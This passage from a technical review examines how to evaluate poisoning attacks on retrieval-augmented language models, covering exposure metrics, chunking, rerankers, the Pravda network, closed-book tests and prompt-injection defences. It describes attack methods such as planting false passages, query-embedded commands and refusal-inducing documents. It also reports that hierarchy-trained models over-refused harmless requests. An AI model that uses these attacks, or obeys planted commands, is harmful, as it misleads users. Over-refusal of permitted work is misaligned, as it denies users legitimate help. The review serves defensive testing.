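PIDP-Attack reports an F1 of 0.836 on MS-MARCO, which means that an average of 4.2 of the five retrieved passages were poisoned. Two of the models gave the target answer on 99% of questions (their ASR), so the poison must have reached the model almost every time, usually with one or two clean passages. The F1 alone could not show this, because the average would be the same if 84% of questions had five poisoned passages and the rest had none.

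PoisonedRAG got slightly more poison into the context on MS-MARCO than PIDP-Attack did, yet its attack success rate was 5 to 12 points lower for all eight models. Better retrieval therefore can't explain PIDP-Attack's advantage there. The advantage may come from the instruction in PIDP-Attack's altered query, or from its use of a single target question for the whole dataset.

The last row of the table shows low exposure much more clearly than the paper's own example. An average of 0.12 poisoned passages per question on NQ means that at most 12% of questions were exposed, since each exposed question has at least one, and no MS-MARCO questions were exposed. The models rarely received these passages, though the passages might also have failed to change their answers.

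### Poison that matches the question only in part

Test poison usually matches the exact wording of the test question, which makes exposure higher than it would be with real users. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this match on exposure in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They used 623 queries from two small collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents on health and nutrition), and counted a query as exposed if its poison reached the top ten results. Their main retriever combined BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, with a simple semantic search.

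Exposure was 100% on SciFact and 91% on NFCorpus when five planted documents contained the whole query. Sung and colleagues then gave the planted documents only a few randomly chosen words from each query. On 162 long SciFact queries, exposure fell to 39.5% with two words, about a fifth of the usable words in these queries, but was 89.5% with four. On NFCorpus, where the average query has only 2.5 usable words, two words still gave 84.8% exposure because they were often the whole query. A tester should therefore report what share of the question the poison matches, since the same number of words covers more of a short question than a long one.

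The number of planted documents barely affected exposure when they contained the full query:

| | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, one planted document | 100% | 88.9% |
| Exposure, five planted documents | 100% | 91.0% |
| Relevant document in the top ten, no poison | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| Relevant document in the top ten, one planted | 64.7% | 60.7% |
| Relevant document in the top ten, five planted | 54.7% | 55.1% |

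The additional documents mostly pushed out relevant ones. The cutoff rule predicts this when the planted documents are similar, because exposure depends only on the highest-ranked one. This result also gives some reason to doubt that the rise in ASR with n in *PIDP-Attack* came mainly from exposure, although the retrievers, collections and values of k differ.

When a tester plants poison for many questions at once, a query may retrieve poison meant for a different question. When Sung and colleagues did this on NFCorpus, 80.5% of queries to the semantic search retrieved their own poison, but 96.6% retrieved poison meant for any query. On average, 7.2 of the top ten documents were poisoned. A tester should log both rates, because poison for another question may displace clean passages without supporting the target answer. The experiments covered only retrieval, so they don't show the effect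 on the ASR.

### Chunking and reworded questions

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, argue that earlier studies overestimated how well poisoning works because they indexed each false passage whole, whereas real systems split longer documents into chunks. If a chunk boundary falls inside the passage, one chunk may match the question but lack the target answer, while the other may contain the answer but match the question too weakly to be retrieved.

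Hu and colleagues placed one short poisoned text per question inside a longer document, cut the documents into chunks of 128 tokens, and gave the model three chunks. On questions about Harry Potter, the strongest of four earlier attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of 54% with Llama3-8B. Their own attack, which they trained to survive this processing, had an ASR of 88%. Earlier papers reported ASRs above 90% for their own attacks, but some of the difference may come from other settings, since *PoisonedRAG* planted five passages per question.

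Chunking can also damage the poison without keeping it out of the context. Hu and colleagues trained a version of their attack without the part that prepares it for document processing. The retriever still returned its poison for 91% of questions, compared with 100% for the full version, but the attack success rate fell from 88% to 59% with Llama3-8B and to 62% with Qwen3-8B. Lower exposure explains at most 9 points of these drops, so at least 17 points were lost after retrieval. The log should record whether the retrieved chunk came from a poisoned document and whether it contains the target answer. Otherwise a fragment without the target answer counts as exposure, and the model appears to resist a claim that was not in its context.

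Chunk size had mixed effects in these tests. Larger chunks are less likely to split the poison, which helped some of the earlier attacks, but they also surround it with more unrelated text. Pereira and colleagues found no consistent difference between chunks of 512 and 768 tokens. They planted each false paragraph as a separate document, so it probably fit into one chunk at either size.

Rewording the questions reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the earlier attacks by a further 40% to 50%, compared with 7% for the attack that Hu and colleagues trained. They report only the ASR for this test, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the poison being retrieved less often. A tester can find out by giving the reworded question to the retriever and the original question to the model.

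### Rerankers, duplicates and filters

A reranker can change which passages reach the model only if it chooses from more candidates than the model will see. If it only reorders the same k passages, the model still sees all of them. This may be why reranking did little against the attack tested by Hu and colleagues, which still had an ASR of 78%. They say the order of the passages hardly affects the answer, which suggests that the reranker left the set of passages unchanged.

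Sung and colleagues tested a reranker that chose ten documents from 50, penalising any that resembled those it had already chosen. Exposure stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91% on NFCorpus. Removing near-copies lowers m, but one remaining copy still exposes the question. Deduplication, which deletes repeated documents from the index, has the same limit. Wang and colleagues recommend filtering duplicate content but don't test it. A tester who measures only exposure might conclude that deduplication does nothing, even if it cuts the poisoned passages from five to one.

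Filters can remove poison completely, but they may also remove useful documents. When Sung and colleagues rejected documents that contained nearly all of the query's words, exposure to the full-query poison fell to zero on both SciFact and NFCorpus. Ranking quality without an attack, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell slightly on SciFact (from 0.465 to 0.440) but halved on NFCorpus (from 0.267 to 0.134). The filter was less effective when the planted documents contained only four of the query's words, with exposure still at 78.0% on SciFact and 22.3% on NFCorpus.

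A tester should log the candidates before and after each stage. If the retriever ranks the poison second and a filter then drops it, the system depends on that filter to keep the poison out, and a different kind of poison may get through. If the poison instead ranks five hundredth, the filter makes no difference.

### How much the retriever, k and the dataset matter

Pereira and colleagues compared these influences in one experiment with 432 configurations. They varied the dataset (HotpotQA or MS-MARCO), the retriever, k (2, 3 or 5), the chunking, the generator, and the number of databases and how many of them contained poison. The retrievers were BM25, a dense retriever that compares embeddings, and a graph retriever that follows links between related documents. A regression then estimated the average effect of each choice, shown here in percentage points:

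| Change | Effect on exposure | Effect on ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Graph retriever instead of BM25 | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| Dense retriever instead of BM25 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| MS-MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −10.3 | at most 4.4 either way |
| k = 5 instead of k = 2 | +9.2 | at most 4.4 either way |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | none | +16.9 |

The "at most 4.4" entries are upper bounds because the paper lists only the five largest effects on each measure, and the fifth largest for ASR was 4.4 points. The generator can't affect exposure because it runs after retrieval.

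The choice of generator affected ASR more than any other single factor, and all of this effect arose after the poison had reached the prompt. gpt-oss-120b's abstention rate was also 8.0 points lower than Llama 4 Scout's, and its rate of correct answers was 8.8 points lower.

For the graph retriever, ASR fell by about as much as exposure did, so lower exposure could explain most of the drop. But abstention rose by 7.8 points, so the model may also have been reacting to the different passages. For the dense retriever, ASR fell by more than exposure did, so lower exposure can't explain the whole improvement. Better clean passages probably contributed, since correct answers rose by 9.8 points.

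Raising k from 2 to 5 exposed more questions to poison without a comparable rise in ASR. The extra clean passages may have offset the extra exposure, but this experiment can't confirm that because m and the number of clean passages changed together. Adding a clean second database lowered the ASR by 4.4 points, and poisoning that database too raised it by 6.2.

These averages also don't show how heavily the retriever's effect depended on the dataset. The dense and graph retrievers gave much more protection on MS-MARCO than on HotpotQA. Pereira and colleagues used only 100 pairs of questions, chosen for their similarity across the two datasets, and only one method of writing the poison. That method puts the question into the first sentence and repeats its key terms, which makes a keyword retriever such as BM25 more likely to retrieve the poison. In the tests by Sung and colleagues, where the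 poison contained the full query and some added text, a small dense retriever was at least as exposed as BM25. Both reached 100% on SciFact, and on NFCorpus the rates were 98.8% for the dense retriever and 87.6% for BM25. So the results don't support a general rule that dense retrievers keep poison out better.

### The Pravda network and data voids

Public chatbots that search the web are harder to test because outsiders can't see the prompt. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts its output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their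 answers. Critics say the network floods the web with text so that chatbots absorb it in training or find it through search, a strategy they call "LLM grooming".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. In April 2025 they ran 13 prompts on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, repeating each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim.

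The study attributes most of the citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. Ten of the prompts concerned narrow claims, five of them taken from NewsGuard's report, and produced all 34 citations in 320 answers. The other three concerned widely debunked claims and produced none in 96 answers. This pattern fits the cutoff rule. On a well-covered topic, many clean pages match the question, so c_k is high and they displace the false page. In a data void, c_k is low, so a false page can reach the model even if it is only a mediocre match. A test that uses only widely debunked claims will therefore tend to underestimate exposure.

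Alyukov and colleagues treat the pattern as evidence against grooming because they would expect successful grooming to produce citations on all kinds of prompts. But an operator who floods the web would also succeed most on topics nobody else has written about, and the researchers accept that some data voids may be artificial. Their results are good evidence about where exposure happens but weaker evidence about whether the network's strategy works.

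The dispute over the rate is partly about what to count. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, for using obscure prompts, and for counting answers that repeated a claim in order to flag it as false. But their own audit was small, and more than half its prompts differed from NewsGuard's. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary users see these claims, because both studies chose prompts based on known falsehoods.

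Citations were also a poor guide to hijacks. Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda citations, but Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. Most answers that cited Pravda called the claims unverified or linked them to disinformation, while about a third presented them as one side of conflicting reports. Of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, 17 did not use a Pravda link as evidence. Those 17 may have come from other websites, uncited pages or the model's training, and telling which would require a log of the prompts.

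Tests from 2026 still give a wide range of results. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited Pravda on 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. In July, the British think tank Demos published a test of models from five companies on 50 narratives from a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports that 16.6% of answers used the material in ways that could spread it, 52% rejected or refuted the claims, and 30.9% discussed the topic without disclosing that the information came from a sanctioned source. At least one of the models, GPT-4.1 Mini, was available only to developers and is no longer in use, so the figures may not describe the chatbots the public uses now.

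## Checking whether prior knowledge overrode the poison

Even when the false passage was in the prompt, the model may answer correctly because it learned the answer in training. In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang and colleagues describe generation-limited cases in which models prone to refusing ignored the injected instructions, even with poison in the context. Asking the models the attacker's target questions without any passages would show whether they also knew the right answers. This takes only three questions for the combined attack, one per dataset.

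### The closed-book test

The evaluator asks each question without passages (closed-book), then asks it again with the poisoned passage as the only context. The closed-book prompt must leave out the usual instruction to answer only from the passages, or the model may decline to answer. If prior knowledge protects the model, the model should give the false answer much less often on questions it answered correctly closed-book than on the others.

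The generation-limited assistant in the invented example gave the target answer on 12 of 100 questions when one poisoned passage was its only context. Suppose it answered 80 of the 100 correctly closed-book. The 12 hijacks could divide in very different ways:

| | Knew the answer (80 questions) | Did not know it (20 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge explains the resistance | 1 hijack (1%) | 11 hijacks (55%) |
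| Something else explains it | 10 hijacks (13%) | 2 hijacks (10%) |

If the rates are 13% and 10%, the model resisted just as well without knowing the answer, so the evaluator should examine the passage and the instructions instead. Questions whose closed-book answer already matches the target belong in neither column, because the poison has nothing to change.

A single correct answer may be a lucky guess, so the evaluator also needs to estimate the model's confidence. One method is to ask the same question several times with random sampling switched on. Semantic entropy, in its simplest form, measures how much the answers vary. The evaluator groups them by meaning and computes:

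H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers of "1937" give H = 0, while seven of "1937" and three of "1933" give H = 0.61. Another method uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its closed-book answer, if the provider makes them available.

A confidence score doesn't always predict resistance to poisoned context. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that contradicting passages were least persuasive on facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than its popularity did. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) quotes correlations from the underlying study, with magnitudes of 0.27 for change over time, 0.10 for popularity and 0.003 for semantic entropy. Evaluators should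 therefore check that a score predicts adoption of the poisoned answer in their own data before using it to explain a failed attack.

### Confidence and adoption in *ClashEval*

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) made the best-known early measurements in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions about drug dosages, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They first asked each question without the document, then changed the answer in the document and asked again with the document in the prompt. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names and places with variants that ranged from slightly different to comical.

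The table separates cases where only the model's closed-book answer was right from cases where only the document was right. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Model right: kept its answer | Model right: adopted the false one | Document right: adopted the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 86.0 |
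| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 79.3 |

The model adopted the context's answer less often as the token probability of its closed-book answer rose, with a slope between −0.1 and −0.45 depending on the subject. Going from no confidence to complete confidence would therefore lower adoption by 10 to 45 percentage points, so poisoned context could still change many answers the model was sure of.

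Token probabilities were also a poor guide to correctness. Llama 3's closed-book answers had an average token probability of 73%, but only 23% were correct. GPT-4o's averaged 68%, and 47% were correct. Part of the gap is because a per-token average is usually higher than the probability of the whole answer. Still, an evaluator needs to record correctness as well as confidence, since a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer.

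These models are two years old, and the dataset has errors. One printed example gives the Olympic record for 10,000-metre speed skating as 49.45 seconds, presumably because the minutes were left out.

### Does closed-book accuracy explain robustness?

In October 2026, Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, compared closed-book accuracy with robustness to bad documents in five models. They turned each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, into a short reference document. Claude 3 Haiku then corrupted each document in four ways, at three levels of severity:

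- Factual corruption replaces the right answer with a wrong option.
- Contradiction keeps the right answer but adds a claim that another option is correct.
- A numeric typo garbles a figure in the right answer.
- Relevance poisoning adds off-topic sentences.

Each model answered 700 questions with five retrieved documents and a neutral prompt that didn't warn it about errors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the corrupted documents, this percentage is averaged over severity.

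| Model | Closed-book | Clean | Factual corruption | Contradiction | Numeric typo | Relevance poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 92.2 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 92.5 | 99.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 88.6 | 94.0 |

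Yang and colleagues classify factual corruption and contradiction as misleading, and numeric typos and relevance poisoning as reducing the useful information. They expected models to fall back on prior knowledge when information was missing. The small losses in the last two columns don't show that models did so, because those documents still identify the correct option. Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.3% of questions correctly closed-book but 94.0% with off-topic text added, so it must have taken many of the answers from the documents. A test of missing information would need documents that don't contain the answer.

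Qwen3-32B scored 4.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 closed-book but 45 points lower when given factually corrupted documents. Yang and colleagues conclude that closed-book accuracy doesn't predict robustness. Five models are too few to establish that in general, but the comparison shows that a model can answer a question correctly from memory and still get it wrong after reading a misleading document.

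The averages also set an upper limit on how much prior knowledge survived. Qwen3-32B answered 83.1% of questions correctly closed-book and 29.9% under factual corruption, so it kept at most 36% of its correct closed-book answers (29.9 ÷ 83.1). The same calculation gives at most 60% for Sonnet 4, 64% for Llama 3.1 8B, 65% for DeepSeek R1 and 95% for Opus 4.6. The true shares may be lower, because a model may have correctly answered some questions under corruption that it had missed closed-book.

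By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B may have retained its knowledge about as well as DeepSeek R1, and scored lower largely because it had less knowledge to begin with. Even this is uncertain, because some correct answers may be guesses. On four-option questions, a model that had learned only 23% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score 42.3%. Repeating the closed-book test several times, then comparing each question's closed-book answers with the answer given under corrupted context, would settle how much each model retained.

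Opus 4.6 may have had an advantage because a model from the same family wrote the corrupted documents. That can't be the whole explanation, since Sonnet 4 is in the same family and lost almost half its accuracy.

### Newer models

Poisoned context also changes newer models' answers to questions they usually get right without it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 86 multiple-choice questions about psychology, economics and health. The study used only questions that every model answered correctly in at least 80% of closed-book attempts. When given an encyclopaedia-style article supporting a wrong option, the models chose that option in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept their original answers most often.

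This was a hard test because a language model had picked the wrong option most likely to be mistaken for the truth. It shows that knowing the answer isn't enough to prevent a hijack. But the test included no questions whose answers the tested model didn't know, so it can't show how much knowledge reduces the risk.

Jeripity Venkata compared questions that models had got right closed-book with those they had got wrong, and found that prior knowledge explained resistance in only one of five models. He put one false sentence before each of 450 questions about stable facts, such as who directed a film. When the prompt also reminded the model of its closed-book answer, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false claim on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong closed-book and 56.6% of those it had got right. For the other four models, the difference was at most 4.5 points and not statistically significant.

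Other versions of the experiment grouped the questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page, as a rough measure of how often the model met the fact in training. These are the percentages of answers that followed the false sentence:

| Model | Obscure, sentence alone | Famous, sentence alone | Obscure, after answering | Famous, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
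| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

When models were given the false sentence alone, fame hardly mattered except for Llama 4 Maverick. It mattered much more when the model had already answered and the next message introduced the false sentence with a warning that a new source disagreed. The warning may have caused some of the change. Most retrieval systems give no such warning and don't ask the model for its own answer first, so the results for the sentence alone are more relevant to them.

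The near-100% figures may still be too high. Jeripity Venkata scored answers by substring matching, which can count an answer that rejects the false name as one that adopts it. The prompt was also unusual because it gave a bare statement followed by a question about it. A model may treat this as a reading exercise and answer from the statement, even if it learned the correct answer in training. When he told the models to use their own knowledge and warned them that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on only 6% of questions.

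### Implausible and badly made passages

A model can also reject a false claim even when its own closed-book answer is wrong. One question in *ClashEval* asked when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee of the US House of Representatives. The right answer was 1976, but GPT-4o answered 1975 without the context. When the context gave a false date, it adopted 1965 but rejected 1899 and 2053. Across the dataset, models adopted false values less often the further those values were from the truth.

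Some of Llama 4 Maverick's resistance may have the same cause. Jeripity Venkata inspected 60 cases in which the model rejected the false sentence. Most involved questions the model had answered correctly closed-book, but in a minority the false sentence made an impossible claim. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. For factual corruption, the severity levels ranged from a wrong option easily confused with the right one to a clearly inferior option, yet each model's accuracy varied by at most 3 points across levels. For contradictions, severity meant how assertive the false claim was, and the middle level did the most damage in four of the five models. Sonnet 4 scored 41% at that level and about 56% at the other two. However, a language model assigned the severity levels and nobody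 checked them against human judgement, so the errors meant to be obvious may not have been.

An evaluator can separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of implausibility by testing each question with two false values, one close to the truth and one far from it, such as 1947 and 1747 for the bridge. If the model adopts 1947 but rejects 1747, implausibility explains the difference. If it rejects both but adopts similarly close false values on questions it doesn't know, prior knowledge is the better explanation. Using close values throughout also makes the comparison of known and unknown questions fairer, because implausible claims stand out more on familiar topics.

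How the evaluator makes the passage also matters. Jeripity Venkata contrasts a 2021 study, in which models ignored the document about 47% of the time, with a later one in which they followed it about 96% of the time. The 2021 researchers swapped names in existing text, which can leave details that still fit the original name, while the later passages were written fluently from scratch. The studies also used different models, so the writing may not account for the whole difference.

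Another passage may also contradict the poison, so the test for prior knowledge should present the poison alone. In ClashEval, GPT-4o adopted 58% of false answers, but 38% after four related documents were added.

### Do models correct false passages unprompted?

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* cites *DisarmRAG* (Dai and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that modern models sometimes resist poison through self-correction. *DisarmRAG* found that self-correction greatly reduced the success of earlier attacks, but it used common system prompts to activate this behaviour. Its results therefore don't show that models correct false passages without such prompts.

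Luo and colleagues used no system prompt and didn't ask the models to check the document. Across their own questions and two older benchmarks, roughly a third of the multiple-choice responses pointed out the conflict, and GPT-5.4 did so most often. Responses that pointed it out were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Luo and colleagues also had the models complete practical writing tasks using a false document. GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and it corrected the claim most often, while Sonnet 5 refused more often.

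Models do correct false documents unprompted, but they did so less often as the documents became more plausible, which is when correction would help most. The share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. Models also sometimes flagged a conflict in documents based on the correct answer, so an evaluator should measure that rate too before treating a flag as evidence of prior knowledge.

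Reasoning traces, the working that some models write before they answer, can help identify the cause. If a model writes "the passage gives 1947, but the bridge opened in 1937" in its trace, that is fairly good evidence that prior knowledge played a part. The lack of such a note is weaker evidence that it didn't. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers, but Sonnet 5 noted it more often in its answers.

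### The cost of resisting

Relying on prior knowledge protects a model from false passages, but it can also make the model reject true ones. If a bridge toll rises after training, a model that always relies on its training will keep giving the old price. *Task Matters* (2025) finds that relying only on context or only on prior knowledge can do harm, depending on the task.

Wu and colleagues measured this cost with a simple correction. They ranked the token probabilities of the closed-book answers and of the answers given with the document, and used the closed-book answer whenever its percentile was higher. The table shows how two kinds of error changed:

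| Model | Adopted a false answer when the model was right | Kept a wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% → 21% | 4% → 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% → 22% | 6% → 29% |
| Llama 3 | 53% → 22% | 4% → 38% |

The bias rates in the paper are half as large, apparently because Wu and colleagues divided each error count by the total number of cases of both kinds. Falling back on prior knowledge is riskier for a model that knows less. It did the most harm to Llama 3, which had the lowest closed-book accuracy, and the least to GPT-4o, which had the highest.

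Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how often the documents are wrong. Let f be the share of false documents among the cases where either the document or the model is right, but not both. For GPT-4o, the correction removes 39.4 points of false adoption and adds 12.8 points of wrongly kept answers. It reduces the total of these two errors only if:

39.4 × f > 12.8 × (1 − f)

This requires f to be above about 25%, or about 52% for Llama 3. In a well-kept collection with a few poisoned passages, f will usually be far lower, so the correction would do more harm than good across ordinary questions. It could still be worth using where one planted falsehood would have very serious consequences.

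Better models can make both errors less often, adopting fewer false answers and rejecting fewer true ones. In ClashEval, Claude Opus and GPT-4o each adopted about 90% of the true answers when their own were wrong, but Claude Opus adopted half as many false answers as GPT-4o. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Opus 4.6 scored 78.6% without documents, 99.7% with clean documents, and still 74.7% with factually corrupted ones.

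Both tests, however, made the choice easier than it often is in practice. The true documents corrected answers the model had got wrong, where it was probably less confident, while the false ones contradicted answers it knew. The choice is harder when a fact the model learned correctly has since changed. The finding that models are hardest to persuade on changeable facts suggests they may reject such updates. A poisoning test should therefore include true passages that update what the model learned, such as one giving a new toll, and report how many the model accepts alongside the ASR.

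## Checking whether instructions or refusals blocked the poison

A model may also leave a false passage unused because its developer trained it to ignore commands planted in retrieved text, or because a strict operator prompt tells it to decline whenever the passages don't clearly answer the question. Either can lower the attack success rate (ASR) without helping the model recognize false claims, such as a wrong date. A model that ignores a planted command can still answer correctly, but one that declines gives the user no answer.

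### Commands in retrieved text

Some poisoned passages contain a command to the model, with or without a false claim. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker hides the command in a web page, email or document that the model will process, rather than sending it to the model directly.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposes training models to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then the output of tools, including search results. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher ones, as when a user asks a car-sales assistant to reply in Spanish. If the instruction conflicts with them, the model should ignore it where possible and refuse only if it can't otherwise proceed.

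They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request into parts, placed the parts at different priority levels, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-priority one. They treated every instruction in a search result as conflicting.

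The training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and up to 34% on attack types it had not covered. Only describing the hierarchy in the system message, without training, worked much less well. The trained model also more often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks. In a poisoning test, such a model may respond to a planted command by abstaining instead of ignoring the command and answering.

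Later work adds more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five and treats violations of the highest levels as the most severe.

A model can rank instructions by source only if it knows which text came from where, and many poisoning tests don't provide that information. In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang and colleagues deliberately didn't explicitly separate system, user and retrieved instructions. Their attack also adds the injected command to the user's query, so even a model that ranked instructions perfectly would give the command the user's authority. Testers should therefore record where in the prompt the passages and any commands appear.

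### Injection results from 2026

The newest models resist planted commands far better than their predecessors, but the results depend heavily on the test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these success rates on a benchmark of indirect injections:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
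| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |

The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark, but Anthropic published the figures. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

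Gray Swan has since launched its own tracker, which includes newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* puts the success rate within 15 attacks at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts it at 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models generally did worse. All eight models in the main *PIDP-Attack* comparison were open-weight, so a command that worked on them may fail against a leading closed model.

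The setting and any additional safeguards also matter. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, and VentureBeat later did the same for Opus 4.8:

| Model and setting | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
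| Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

Without safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 4.8 was about 14 times as likely to succeed in this coding test as on the benchmark above. Part of the difference is probably due to the coding test's adaptive attacker, who adjusts the attack to the model's responses. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates for commands sent directly in chat but higher ones for commands that arrived through tools and external content, a category that includes retrieved passages.

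A single failed attempt is weak evidence of resistance. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would reach about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The reported rates are lower, which suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others. A tester who tries only one version of a command per question can't tell which kind of scenario they are testing.

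### Why false facts get through

An instruction hierarchy gives a model no reason to reject a false statement. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won their game. One search result contains a malicious command, and another gives the score as 121–105. The model ignores the command and reports the score, as it should.

If the attacker had changed the score instead, the hierarchy would not have blocked it, because a false answer to the user's factual question contains no conflicting instruction. The training even encourages the model to keep using the rest of the retrieved text after ignoring a command. Xu and colleagues likewise note in their survey that injection detection and model alignment can reduce harm after retrieval but don't prevent corpus poisoning by themselves.

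Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, tested injection defences against documents with and without commands. Their documents aimed to make the system refuse to answer. Some contained an explicit command, while others contained strings of words that an automated search had found to produce refusals. The defences, StruQ and SecAlign, both fine-tune a model to separate instructions from data. These are the shares of 20 NQ questions that the documents blocked when the intended refusal was a lack of information:

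| Model | Document | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Command | 45% | 60% | 5% |
| Llama-7B | No command | 60% | 80% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | Command | 55% | 15% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | No command | 35% | 40% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Command | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | No command | 35% | 50% | 5% |

StruQ protected two of the three models against commands but none of them against documents without commands. SecAlign reduced both kinds of attack, so a defence built against injection can sometimes also stop text without commands. Each question is worth five points, so small differences mean little.

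SecAlign's success doesn't show that it would stop a fluent false passage. The strings without commands had an average perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model) of 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. A well-written passage that gives 1947 for the bridge wouldn't be unusual in this way.

A tester can find out whether a command affected the result by planting the same false claim with and without it. If the claim succeeds alone but fails with the command, the command triggered the model's resistance to injection, and an attacker could leave it out. If the original poison contained no command, that resistance can't explain why it failed.

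### A prompt that makes refusal the default

*In RAG We Trust* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how much the usual instruction to answer only from the passages can affect a model that already knows the answers.

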